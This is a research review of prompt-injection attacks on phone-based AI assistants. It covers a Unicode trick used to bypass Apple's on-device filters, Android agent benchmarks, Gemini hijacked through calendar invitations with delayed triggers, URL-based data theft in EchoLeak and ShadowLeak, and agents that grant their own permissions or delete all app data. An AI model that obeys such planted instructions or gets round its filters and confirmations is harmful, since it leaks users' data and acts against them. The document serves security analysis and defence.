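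The researchers got past the filters by using a feature of Unicode, the standard for encoding text, that exists for languages written from right to left. They stored the harmful words in one order and had the screen display them in another, so the user could read words that the filters didn't recognize.

This disguise suits messages meant for people. A tool would receive the characters in their stored order, so it would probably garble an email address in a tool call. But an attacker might not need a disguise for a tool call, because the filters appear to look for offensive or dangerous content, and an instruction to forward Thursday's appointments contains neither.

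### What the 76% counts

RSAC assembled its 100 test prompts from three collections. The first held tasks a developer might give the model, such as converting a text to American spelling. The second held offensive or harmful strings that the researchers wrote by hand. The third held paragraphs from random Wikipedia articles, which stood in for the harmless part of an email or web page.

For each test, the researchers drew one item at random from each collection. They built an attack that told the model to output the harmful string, hid the attack in the Wikipedia text, and sent everything to the model through the operating system. The attack succeeded if the string came back despite the model's training and both filters.

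The 76% figure therefore measures control over the model's output. The tests didn't involve a user's calendar, a tool call or an attempt to send data to anyone, so they are only indirect evidence about data theft. They are good evidence that a stranger's text could make an app display a false or abusive message, which is a real harm and requires no tools.

The 76 successes in 100 tests are compatible with an underlying rate of about 67% to 83%. The choice of prompts probably affects the figure more than this sampling error does. RSAC gives no success rate for plainly worded instructions, so the tests don't show how much the optimized strings contributed. Making a model repeat an exact string is also demanding, so an attacker who only wants a summary to leave out a warning might succeed more often.

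### Health data, family videos and a million users

The claims about private data come from RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, a companion article for general readers. It warns that an attacker might get all of a user's health data from the fitness app SmartGym, or the family videos they edited in VLLO. The researchers don't describe an attack on either app, but reason that whoever controls the model can use any data and functions the app makes available to it. The technical article is more careful, adding that the impact depends on the developer's other defenses.

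Injected instructions can leak a user's health data only if an app gives the model all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: text from strangers, access to health records and a way to send them out. If a fitness app uses the model only to comment on the user's own workouts, strangers have no way to insert instructions.

RSAC also estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people were already using apps that could expose them to the attack. The researchers counted App Store reviews for the apps that Apple had highlighted as using the on-device model by September 2025. They estimated total downloads by assuming that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write a review, then estimated how many of those downloads were recent enough to include the AI features.

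For example, an app with 1,000 reviews would have between 20,000 and 200,000 downloads. Because the assumption about reviews varies tenfold, the final estimate does too. Even the upper end of that estimate is about 0.5% of the 200 million devices that RSAC believed could run Apple Intelligence at the time.

The estimate may be too low because it leaves out apps Apple hadn't highlighted, or too high because an app that uses the on-device model doesn't necessarily feed it text from strangers. The researchers had seen no sign of anyone using the attack outside their lab.

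Moonlock's *Apple Intelligence can be hijacked using prompt injection* misreported the estimate as up to a million apps. The researchers were counting users, and they began with a short list of apps, so their method couldn't have produced a count of a million apps. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* and Fox News' *Is Apple Intelligence on your iPhone really secure?* (2026) correctly reported the estimate as a number of users.

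### The model has changed since

RSAC told Apple about the attack on 15 October 2025. Apple strengthened its defenses in iOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026, and reviewed the technical article before publication. Fox News notes that Apple hasn't publicly described every change. The researchers don't report repeating their 100 tests after the update, so their work doesn't show how much the attack success rate fell.

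The same update replaced the model. In *Hello Developer* (2026), Apple told developers that the new version was better at following instructions and calling tools, and asked them to test their prompts again. Apple also adjusted the guardrails to block harmless content less often. Better instruction-following may make the model stick more closely to the developer's instructions, or it may make the model follow an attacker's more reliably.

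Apple has since rebuilt the model again. NowSecure, a company that tests mobile apps, reports in *iOS 27 security* (2026) that the iOS 27 version accepts images as well as text. NowSecure expects the model to remain vulnerable to injected instructions but gives no test results. Apps can also let the model call tools that read text and barcodes in pictures, according to Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*. Text that a stranger wrote on a poster could therefore enter the prompt through a photograph.

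The 76% was measured on a model that up-to-date iPhones no longer run, but it still shows that running a model on the phone and filtering its input and output didn't prevent prompt injection.

### Android agents that operate other apps

Researchers working with Android have tested agents that can operate almost anything on the phone, whereas the model RSAC tested had nothing to operate. The agents read the screen, then tap, scroll and type as a person would. Many rely on the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that Android provides for tools such as screen readers.

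In August 2026, *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues) tested two of these agents, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, on real Android phones connected to a computer. The researchers planted instructions in places such as notifications, a web page, a contact's details, and text that the agent could read but a person couldn't see.

One test closely resembles the planted invitation in earlier examples. The user asked for a summary of the day's events, and one event's description contained instructions for the agent to open Settings, find the phone's build number and include it in the answer. A build number isn't very sensitive, but the agent had to abandon the user's task and open another app to get it, so the test is a reasonable stand-in for a more harmful attack.

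The paper's summary highlights an attack success rate of 0.822 for MobileRun and 0.150 for Mobile-Use. That looks like a big advantage for Mobile-Use's design, but the two agents were also running different language models. The full results cover all four combinations:

| Agent | With Gemma4:31B | With Qwen3.6:35B |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | 82.2% | 54.4% |
| Mobile-Use | 75.0% | 15.0% |

Changing the model changed the result by 28 percentage points in MobileRun and 60 in Mobile-Use. When both agents used Gemma, their results differed by only 7 points.

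Even the comparisons within one column aren't quite fair to MobileRun. Its averages include an attack on a guide file that Mobile-Use doesn't have, and that attack succeeded every time. They also combine four configurations, two of which didn't use screenshots. Mobile-Use had one configuration, in which several components worked together and had access to screenshots.

The detailed results allow a closer comparison on the eight attacks that both agents faced. The MobileRun configuration most similar to Mobile-Use had an attack success rate of 57.5% with Gemma and 45% with Qwen, so it did better than Mobile-Use with Gemma and worse with Qwen. Each of these rates comes from only 40 trials, five per attack, so I wouldn't put much weight on either difference, and they don't establish that one design is safer.

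Attack success rates also depend on how success is defined. Deivasigamani and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent found the build number and revealed it. Mobile-Use with Qwen did so in 15% of trials, but it took at least one step toward the attacker's goal in 27.5%. In the calendar test, it started the attacker's task in two of the five trials but never finished it. Starting might be enough if the attacker's goal takes only one step, such as deleting a photo.

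### Tests with more harmful goals

*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark of 142 tasks in 13 Android apps running on emulated phones. Its injected instructions try to make the assistant harm the user, for example by disclosing private files, sending messages to the wrong person or buying the wrong product. They appear in emails, texts, web pages, social media posts, stored files and tool output.

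After each run, software checked what had happened on the phone, for example whether an email had gone to the attacker's address. A language model judged the runs that this check couldn't settle. A human expert who reviewed 76 of those judgments agreed with 70 of them.

Attack success rates ranged from 40.4% to 66.9% across six agents. The agent with the lowest rate, MAI-UI-8B, wasn't necessarily the hardest to mislead. It often got lost before it reached the planted text, and Chen and colleagues left those runs out of the calculation. The last column below puts them back in:

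| Agent's model | Runs that reached the planted text | Attacks fully or partly carried out | Attack success rate | Share of all 142 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 130 | 87 | 66.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 120 | 57 | 47.5% | 40% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 89 | 36 | 40.4% | 25% |

Leaving out the failed runs makes sense for measuring how well an agent resists an injection, but a user who wants to know how often something will go wrong needs them included. An agent's incompetence is little reassurance, because a more capable version will reach more of the planted text.

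Partial attacks count as successes here, unlike in *Not an A11y*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 40 attacks and began another 17. If only completed attacks counted, the attack success rate would be 33%.

The benchmark also offers a cleaner test of whether an agent's design matters. Chen and colleagues ran the same Qwen model in a simple agent and in a more elaborate one that could plan, review its own actions and keep notes. Attacks succeeded 51.6% of the time against the simple agent and 52.3% against the elaborate one, so the extra planning and self-review evidently didn't help much, at least with this model. Neither design forced the agent to get approval before risky actions, and the researchers caution that mandatory confirmations or strict tool permissions might produce different results. iOS and app developers can impose limits of this kind.

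*Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Android experiment, tested seven agents on 58 tasks. It altered only parts of the screen that an ordinary outsider could have written, such as a product description. Misleading text written by people worked less often here, 28.8% of the time on average.

The 2025 and 2026 averages can't be compared directly because the tests used different goals, tasks and counting rules, so they aren't evidence that agents became easier to mislead. In the 2025 tests, the attacker only wanted the agent to tap something, leave the app or stop working on the task. The agents were also much weaker, and completed only about 26% of their tasks when there was no attack.

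One of the 2025 runs shows how a success rate can miss serious damage. The user had asked the agent to delete a single recipe. Liu and colleagues had planted a message saying the task was infeasible, so the agent concluded that the app was broken and tried to repair it by clearing all its data. This deleted every recipe, although the planted message hadn't asked for anything to be deleted.

Most of the models in these Android tests are also older than current ones. Human-written attacks now rarely work on recent Gemini models, so attacks in the same tests would probably succeed less often today, at least until attackers adapted.

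### What carries over to the iPhone

These Android agents can read text from strangers and operate other apps. A third-party assistant on an iPhone can do only the first.

Suppose an iPhone user has the event about the build number in their calendar and asks Claude about their day. If Claude has full calendar access, it can read the event, so the instruction reaches the model as it did on Android. The model may try to follow it, but Claude can't open Settings, tap through the menus and read the result.

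The sandbox also keeps some injected instructions from reaching a third-party iPhone assistant, which can't read pop-ups or hidden on-screen text in other apps.

The Android success rates show what can happen when an agent isn't isolated from other apps, so they don't estimate the risk on iOS. They may also overstate the risk from an ordinary Android app, because Deivasigamani and colleagues controlled their phones from a computer through a debugging connection, which gives an agent more power than an installed app has.

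Permission prompts also work differently for an agent that can tap anywhere, because it can answer them itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) studies this problem on Android, using agents whose basic instructions give no guidance on permission prompts, so the model has to decide whether to tap Allow. If it does, it grants the permission without asking the user. A misled iPhone assistant can cause a prompt to appear, but the sandbox stops it from tapping the answer.

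The Android evidence about planted text is more relevant to Siri AI than to Claude because Siri AI can read the screen. But no Android experiment can show how often Apple's risk evaluation would prompt the user to confirm a harmful action.

### The missing experiment

Researchers have already built benchmarks for agents on iOS. In *iOSWorld* (2026), agents operate a simulated iPhone and a language model judges whether they completed the user's task. *iPrefBench* (2026) includes a measure of whether an agent asks the user for information it couldn't otherwise know. Adding malicious emails to a benchmark like these would be useful, but it wouldn't fully show what iOS isolation protects, because the agent in *iOSWorld* can open any app on the simulated phone. Its access is closer to that of the Android agents than to that of a sandboxed app.

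A better experiment would test complete assistants on real iPhones, with the sandbox, permissions and confirmations all working. For an action that the assistant is technically able to take, a simple model of the risk is

P(harm) = r × f × [(1 − c) + c × a].

Here r is the chance that the malicious text reaches the model, and f is the chance that the model then attempts the harmful action. c is the chance that the user sees a confirmation prompt, and a is the chance that they approve it. If the sandbox or a missing permission makes the action impossible, the risk of that harm is zero whatever the model does.

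Existing experiments mostly measure something close to f. As an invented example, suppose the injected text always reaches the model, the model obeys it half the time, and a confirmation appears in 90% of those cases. If users approve 20% of the confirmations, the attack causes harm 14% of the time. If they approve 90%, it causes harm about 46% of the time. An attack success rate for the model alone therefore isn't enough to determine how dangerous an assistant is.

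Researchers could measure the rest by setting up iPhones with test accounts, fake personal data and several common combinations of permissions. They would plant instructions in invitations, emails and web pages, then ask each assistant to do ordinary tasks. They would record any stolen data on a server they control and check the phones for deleted events, altered reminders and unwanted messages. They would have to continue the test into later conversations to catch instructions stored in a timer or reminder.

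The experiment would also need attackers who adapt to each assistant. It would need ordinary requests with no attack as well, to measure how often the defenses interrupt legitimate work. Volunteers who don't know which requests are malicious should answer the confirmation prompts, since a security researcher expecting an attack would probably catch more attacks than an ordinary user would.

Researchers could run most of this testing without Apple's help. They could count how often Siri AI asks for confirmation and how often harm follows anyway, though they couldn't turn off its risk evaluation to measure its effect. No one appears to have published such a test for Siri AI, Claude or an app built on Apple's on-device model.

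## Attacks on assistants in use and flaws in iOS permission checks

Researchers have attacked assistants from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in the versions customers were using. The assistants misused access they legitimately had, so the researchers didn't have to break into a phone or an account. iOS has also had bugs that let an app read data without the required permission. Apple can fix such a bug with an update, but an update does much less to stop an assistant from misusing a permission the user gave it.

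### Calendar invitations that misled Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini through its web app, its phone app and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. An attacker would have needed the victim's email address but no expertise in machine learning.

A typical attack went like this:

1. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. Other versions used the subject line of an email.
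2. The user asked Gemini about upcoming events. The agent that handles the calendar returned them, including the malicious title.
3. The title reached Gemini's main model, which plans each task and decides which other agents to use.
4. The instructions told the model to wait. When the user next said something like "thanks", the model carried out the attacker's action.

Delaying the injected instruction until the user's next message bypassed one of Google's safeguards, which lets only the main model start another agent and keeps each agent's working material private. The main model still receives each agent's output, so an instruction in that output stays in the conversation and can take effect when the user sends another message.

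A delay like this could also make the attack harder for Siri AI's risk evaluation to detect. If the evaluation covered only the latest request, it would include the user's thanks but no text from a stranger. It would have to include the earlier conversation to catch the attack.

In the researchers' homes, Gemini opened the windows, turned on the boiler and switched on the lights. On their phones, it opened a Zoom link and streamed video of the user to the attacker's meeting. It also opened a web page that started a download and revealed the user's approximate location through the phone's IP address. The researchers stole data by getting Gemini to put the titles of six meetings into a web address and open it. A version of this attack sent by email leaked the subject line of another email.

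*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) classes the Zoom attack as spyware and describes it in malware terms. It calls the step in which the title gives Gemini a new role "privilege escalation". In ordinary malware, that term usually means the program gains rights it didn't have. Here, the operating system gave Gemini no new rights, and Zoom already had access to the camera.

### Which attacks needed Android

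Nassi and colleagues list 14 attacks. Six opened another app on the phone, which worked only on Android. The other eight didn't require opening another app, although the researchers note that Gemini may have more tools on Android than on an iPhone.

| Attack | Risk rating | Rating with the suggested defenses | Android only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user | Critical | Medium | Yes |
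| Stealing emails | Critical | Medium | Yes |
| A worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium | Yes |
| Opening windows | Critical | Medium | No |
| Stealing meeting details | Very high | Medium | Yes |
| Phishing | Very high | Medium | No |
| Finding the user's location | High | Low | Yes |
| Turning on the boiler | High | Low | No |
| Turning on the lights | High | Low | No |
| Giving an abusive answer | High | Low | No |
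| Downloading a file | Medium | Very low | Yes |
| Deleting or adding events | Medium | Very low | No |
| Spam | Medium | Very low | No |
| False information | Low | Very low | No |

Three of the four critical attacks needed Android, so an iPhone would have prevented much of the worst harm. But five of the remaining eight are still rated high or above. An assistant can open a window through Google Home without escaping its sandbox on the phone.

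The restriction to Android is also weaker evidence about iPhone security in late 2026 than it was in early 2025, because Siri AI can run actions inside other apps, which Gemini could do only on Android. Apple's risk evaluation now has to stop an attack that Gemini could not carry out on an iPhone.

The list also includes two attacks that are not new demonstrations. Someone else had already shown the false-information attack, and the paper describes the worm as something attackers could build from the email theft.

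### How the researchers rated the risk

The ratings come from a method that Nassi and colleagues adapted from a security standard for cars. They scored each attack's impact by its worst effect on the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy. They scored its likelihood by averaging six factors, each from 0 to 3: the equipment needed, the expertise needed, how often the attack is possible, how much the attacker must know, how long preparation takes, and what the user has to do.

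For most of the attacks, by the researchers' definitions, this gives

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

which counts as "very likely" because it is above 2.4. None of the six factors measures how often Gemini obeyed the instructions. "Very likely" therefore means that an attack was easy to attempt, and it shouldn't be compared with the attack success rates from controlled experiments.

The paper reports that 73% of the threats rate high or above, but in its list the figure is 10 out of 14, or 71%. The difference doesn't matter much, since the researchers assigned the scores themselves and another team might reasonably have given the threat involving a boiler a lower score.

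Their estimate of what defenses would achieve is less reliable. They suggest a combination that includes isolating agents from one another, limiting how many tools run in succession, and comparing what the assistant does with and without the outside text. They assume that an attacker would then need advanced expertise, a cluster of processors and months of preparation. This lowers the average likelihood score to 7/6 (about 1.17), just under the 1.2 cutoff for "unlikely". If one factor scored one point higher, the average would be 1.33 and all the attacks with critical impact would go from medium risk back to high.

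That could easily happen. Google's researchers have since used teams of AI agents to develop adaptive attacks automatically, which reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs.

### What Google changed

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In June, Google called the techniques "theoretical" in a statement but said it had sped up its work on defenses because of them. It had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google said it had tested these defenses internally and deployed them to all users before the researchers published.

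The first two changes limit what a misled assistant can do. Confirmation lets the user stop Gemini from opening a window, and stricter handling of web addresses makes it harder to use them to send data out. The classifiers are probabilistic, and similar detectors have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. But they may be the only one of the three changes that helps when an attack makes the assistant give a false answer, since that requires neither a sensitive action nor a web address.

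Users can keep some malicious invitations away from the assistant by changing a Google Calendar setting. Calendar can add invitations only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. The known-senders option doesn't protect against a spouse or colleague, whom the researchers consider plausible attackers. Google warns that this option may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts.

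### Data that never passes through the phone

If an assistant runs on a company's servers, an attacker may be able to steal data without involving the user's device. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one such attack, which used a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. Researchers sent an email containing instructions, and Copilot retrieved other material from the organization and put it into a request that the attacker could observe. The user didn't have to click anything.

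Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. The company said it knew of no attacks on customers.

ShadowLeak was a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker sent an email containing instructions, hidden from view, for the agent to find sensitive messages, put their data in a web address and visit it. OpenAI's servers made that visit, so the user's browser and an employer's monitoring software on the device might have had no record of it. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

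Both attacks would work the same way if the user asked their question on an iPhone, because the phone doesn't send the request that carries the data out.

### What Siri sent to Apple

A month after Google's statement on Gemini, another dispute was intensifying over what the older Siri sent to Apple. *AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025) analyzed Siri's network traffic for the security company Lumia, and Magid presented the results at the Black Hat conference that August. This research concerns how Apple handled data. It doesn't involve injected instructions or data sent to an attacker.

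Magid ran the tests on a Mac, using a proxy program to intercept traffic between the Mac and servers. Siri's software normally rejects the proxy on some connections, so Magid modified the running software to accept it. The results may differ in some details on an iPhone.

Asking Siri for the time produced no traffic, but asking about the weather sent Apple the Mac's precise location and a list of weather apps. The list included a Windows app inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on the Mac). The same request contained the title of a confidential document, apparently because Siri had included information about audio playback. Other traffic listed the open apps.

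When Magid used Siri to send a WhatsApp message, Siri sent Apple's servers the text and the recipient's phone number. It did this even after Magid turned off the setting that lets Siri learn from WhatsApp. The message still went through when Magid blocked the connection to those servers, which suggests Siri didn't need to send Apple the text. WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption didn't keep the text from Apple, because Siri had the message before WhatsApp did. Messages typed in WhatsApp itself weren't affected.

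Apple told Magid that these servers aren't part of Private Cloud Compute, so users couldn't assume that Apple's strongest privacy promises covered everything they said to Siri. It was also hard for users to tell which privacy policy applied. According to Magid, a question about the weather went to Siri's servers, but asking Siri to put the same question to ChatGPT used Apple Intelligence and came under a different policy.

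Magid reported the findings in February 2025. In March, Apple acknowledged the issue and said it would work on a fix. In July, it said the problem came from third-party services' use of SiriKit, the interface that then connected apps to Siri, and not from Apple Intelligence. Magid found the same behavior with iMessage, Apple's own service, and with a test app built directly from Apple's documentation, which makes it hard to blame WhatsApp.

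Magid's findings show that users can have little idea what a system assistant sends along with their requests. Siri AI has since replaced the system Magid tested, so the findings don't show what an iPhone sends today.

### Two ways around a permission prompt

Siri's access to WhatsApp messages was part of Apple's design. In the next two cases, iOS failed to enforce its own rules. Both involve Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), the part of Apple's systems that prompts users for permission and enforces their choices.

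The first flaw was in Shortcuts, the app for building automations. *Details on Apple's Shortcuts Vulnerability* (Jabin, 2024) describes a malicious shortcut that could take photos, contacts, files or copied text and send them to a website without prompting the user. It used an action meant for expanding shortened web links, which Shortcuts hadn't treated as a way to send out private data, though any action that contacts a web address can be used that way.

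The attacker had to get the user to install the shortcut. That isn't far-fetched, because people often share shortcuts online, but it makes the name of one government advisory, WA SOC's *Zero-Click Apple Shortcuts Vulnerability* (2024), misleading. Apple fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-23204, in iOS 17.3 by adding permission checks. (A CVE number is a public identifier for a software flaw.)

Jamf, which makes software for managing Apple devices, found the second flaw. Jamf Threat Labs' *Unauthorized access to iCloud* (2024) explains how a malicious app could exploit Apple's Files app. While the user was moving or copying a file in a folder the malicious app could access, the malicious app redirected part of the file's path. Apple's software then copied or moved data that the malicious app had no right to access, without showing a prompt.

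This was another confused deputy attack. The Files app and a system process behind it have entitlements that ordinary apps lack, and the malicious app got them to use those entitlements on its behalf. Apple's software checked for redirected paths, but the malicious app redirected the path after the copying had started.

Jamf's detailed analysis describes a narrower exposure than the start of its article, which suggests that the flaw exposed health data, the camera and the microphone. The attack worked only if the attacker knew the name of the folder holding the files, and iOS protected most apps' files by storing them in folders with random names. iCloud documents were easier to steal because their folders have the same names on every device, and Jamf demonstrated the attack on WhatsApp backups stored there. The flaw didn't affect data that apps request through Apple's dedicated interfaces.

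To exploit CVE-2024-44131, an attacker needed a malicious app on the phone and a user who moved or copied files at the right moment. Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 18.

An injected instruction couldn't have exploited the Files flaw through an ordinary assistant, because the model can only call the tools its developer provided, and few developers would build one that swaps a file path in the middle of a copy. If an assistant could create and run shortcuts, though, an injected instruction might get the model to assemble the same harmless-looking actions that exploited the Shortcuts flaw.

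### Flaws in Siri and App Intents

Apple's 2026 security notes list several flaws in the parts of iOS that assistants depend on. These come from Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.5 and iPadOS 26.5* (2026) and Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* (2026):

| Part of iOS | What the flaw allowed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| App Intents | A malicious app could break out of its sandbox | iOS 26.5 |
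| Shortcuts | An app could access sensitive data | iOS 26.5 |
| FileProvider, which handles shared and synced files | An app could access sensitive data | iOS 26.5 |
| Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about images | Someone with physical access could get sensitive data while the phone was mirrored to a Mac | iOS 26.5 |
| Siri | An app could access sensitive data | iOS 26.6 |
| Contacts | An app could add contacts without authorization | iOS 26.6 |

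The App Intents flaw is the most serious for isolation. App Intents let Siri act inside an app without removing the barriers between apps, but this bug let a malicious app get past them. Apple describes the cause only as a "logic issue", so outsiders can't tell whether the escape involved Siri. The iOS 26.6 notes list two more sandbox escapes, in Game Center and in a basic code library, so assistant features are one of several sources of such bugs.

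New flaws appeared in Shortcuts and FileProvider about two years after the ones that Jabin and Jamf found. Apple fixed the new Shortcuts flaw by adding a consent prompt, so the protection now depends partly on how the user answers.

An assistant might message only people in the user's contacts, to stop an injection from choosing the recipient. A malicious app could get past that rule by adding a second "Priya" with the attacker's number. No one appears to have demonstrated this combined attack.

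A flaw in iMessage could have caused a similar problem. MacRumors' *Here's What Apple Fixed in iOS 27.2.1 and macOS 27.2.1* (2026) reports that it let a remote attacker join a group chat and receive its messages. If Siri AI had sent a party invitation to that chat, the attacker could have received it even though the user had approved the right message to the right group.

The iOS 27 update in September fixed 126 security flaws, including 20 in the kernel, the core of the operating system that enforces its restrictions (Ofonagoro, 2026, *iOS 27 Fixes 126 Security Flaws, Including 20 Kernel Issues*). One of the kernel flaws could give a malicious app root access, or full administrative control, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 and iOS 26.7 Fix More Than 100 Security Bugs* (2026). Apple also released iOS 26.7, which includes 75 of the same fixes, for people who didn't want to upgrade.

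These totals depend partly on how many people are looking for flaws and what tools they use, so they don't show that iOS is becoming less secure. Apple credits researchers at Anthropic, working with Claude, with finding two of the WebKit bugs it fixed in iOS 26.5 and 26.6. The same tools could help attackers find bugs before Apple fixes them.

*Too Private to Tell* describes another attack on Apple Intelligence, in which an attacker could steal the anonymous tokens that give a device access to Apple's AI service and use them on a different device. The attack relies on a flaw in how Apple checks who may use the service, not on an app's permissions or injected text, so it doesn't extend what a misled assistant can read.

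### What is known about real attacks

Criminals and spies exploit flaws in iOS. In September 2026, Apple fixed a bug in its graphics software that it believed someone had used against a small number of people, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.7.1 Fixes Vulnerability Used in Targeted Attacks* (2026). The bug meant a malicious file could make the phone run the attacker's code. The attack didn't depend on an assistant, but like an injection, it began with content from a stranger.

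There is much less evidence that attackers have used the flaws closer to assistants. Western Australia's advisory listed no known exploit for the Shortcuts flaw in February 2024, although it listed one for another flaw fixed in iOS 17.3. Apple didn't report attacks using any of the flaws it fixed in iOS 26.6, as 9to5Mac's *Apple fixes over 75 security issues with your iPhone* points out.

Researchers developed all the attacks on Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT. *EchoLeak* (2025) calls its subject the "First Real-World Zero-Click Prompt Injection Exploit", but "real-world" means that the product was in use, not that criminals had used the attack.

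The public evidence shows that these attacks are possible but gives little indication of how common they are. The lack of reported victims is weak evidence of safety, because a successful injection leaves few traces. It needn't install anything or crash an app. The assistant uses its normal permissions, and a log of its actions may look like that of an ordinary request. A user who finds an event missing from their calendar will probably assume they deleted it by mistake.

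The companies running the assistants can more easily notice an attack, since they may have records of prompts and tool calls. But privacy protections can limit those records. For example, Apple promises not to keep the data that Private Cloud Compute processes, which makes it harder to investigate an attack later.

Apple's security notes can also be incomplete when they first appear. Apple says it doesn't discuss or confirm a security issue until it has investigated and a fix is available. It may add an entry even later. AppleInsider reports that Apple updated its iOS 26 list to include an already fixed Siri flaw that had given access to private browser tabs without proper authentication.

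Attackers may also have had little reason to target assistants so far. Phishing emails still work for stealing passwords, and until Siri AI arrived in September 2026, few iPhone owners had an assistant that could both read their messages and act inside other apps. The low number of recorded attacks before then is weak evidence of what attackers will do now.

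## How people respond to permission and confirmation prompts

Google responded to the calendar attacks partly by making Gemini require confirmation more often, and Apple fixed the newer Shortcuts flaw by adding a consent prompt. Both changes leave the final decision to the user, so they help only if the user notices that something is wrong.

### Android's installation lists

In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept them all or give up the app. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others in a lab install an app on their own phones. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the lab participants, 42% didn't know the permissions existed.

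Few people understood the permission warnings either. Each survey respondent saw three warnings and chose what each would let an app do, and only 3% got all three right. The lab participants did better, with 24% showing a reasonable understanding. A fifth of the lab participants could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions.

Felt and colleagues suggested that this careful minority could protect everyone else by warning them in app reviews. That could work against a dishonest app, since everyone who installs it gets the same app, but it wouldn't help much against an injected instruction, which may arrive in an email to just one person.

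### Prompts at the moment of use

iOS has asked for permission at the moment an app first needs it since 2012, and Android switched to the same approach in 2015. The user now sees one question at a time, usually while doing something related to it.

People still misjudge what they are granting. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (2021), Shen, Wei and colleagues showed 179 iPhone users four permission prompts each and asked what the app could do if they agreed. Only 8.4% answered every question correctly, and about 70% chose at least one ability that the permission doesn't include. Nearly half of those shown a health prompt for step counts thought that agreeing would also reveal their heart rate.

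They understood the calendar prompt much better. Of those who saw it, 92% knew the app could read their calendar and 84% knew it could add events. Most people who give an assistant access to their calendar therefore know what they are sharing. But they can't learn from the prompt that a stranger's invitation might influence what the assistant does with the calendar.

Clearer wording seems to help people understand permission prompts. In the same survey, 83% understood that "Always allow" lets an app read their location in the background. In a 2013 study, done before the prompt offered that choice, only 17% knew that background apps could have the same access as the app on the screen. The two studies asked different people different questions, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

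More than half of the iPhone users didn't know that the app's developer writes the explanation in the prompt. Experiments have had mixed results on how much that explanation affects people's decisions. In a 2014 experiment with 772 smartphone users, people granted more requests when the prompt gave a reason, whatever the reason was. *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026) tested location prompts on 2,579 Android users and found no such effect. Only 32% of them could identify the last reason they had seen.

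The type of app mattered much more. In Berke and Johnson's experiment, 42.9% of participants refused to share their location with a wallpaper app, but only 2.4% refused to share it with a ride-share app. People seem to judge whether that kind of app should need the data. That is a sensible test for a wallpaper app, but a general assistant passes it almost every time because it has a plausible use for the calendar, contacts, location and health records.

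People can also misunderstand what refusing a prompt does. iPhone apps must ask before tracking a user's activity across other companies' apps. *Exploring User Motivations Behind iOS App Tracking Transparency Decisions* (Hutton and Ellis, 2023) studied 312 people's answers to this prompt. The University of Bath reports that 43% were confused or unclear about what tracking meant, and 24% thought it meant sharing the phone's physical location. *ATTention Please!* (Mohamed, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2024) found misleading or unclear wording in 59% of the tracking requests from 4,000 iOS apps. It also found that iPhone users believed refusing would protect all their sensitive data, although iOS itself withholds only an advertising identifier.

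### A permission and a confirmation

Because iOS asks for a permission only once, the user's answer also covers later requests that injected instructions trigger. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) pointed out that nobody knows whether users would approve an app's later requests if iOS asked again.

Users can change app permissions in Settings, but few review them regularly. When Shen and colleagues interviewed 20 smartphone users, two said they reviewed their permissions regularly and eight said they never did. When looking at their settings during the interview, five quickly found permissions they hadn't expected.

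A confirmation prompt covers only one action, so it gives the user a chance to stop an attack in progress. To do this, it must show whatever the attacker may have changed, such as a message's recipient and text or a payment's amount and payee.

### What people approve when an agent asks

The largest published figures come from coding agents, which ask before running commands on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts.

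This approval rate isn't an error rate, because most of the requests are legitimate. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a careful user might refuse it, along with 30 legitimate requests they have changed their mind about, and approve 96.9%. A careless user who refuses the same 30 but approves the harmful one approves 97%. The two rates are almost identical, although only the careful user stopped the attack.

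To measure how often people approve requests they should refuse, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is evidence of habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls it "approval fatigue". Habituation may also lead people to turn the prompts off. By June, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

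Anthropic published the experiment to support replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. An iPhone owner asked about deleting their own photos has more at stake, and the question is easier to understand than a shell command.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a situation closer to everyday phone use. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 11 actions that the user's tasks required and seven that went beyond them.

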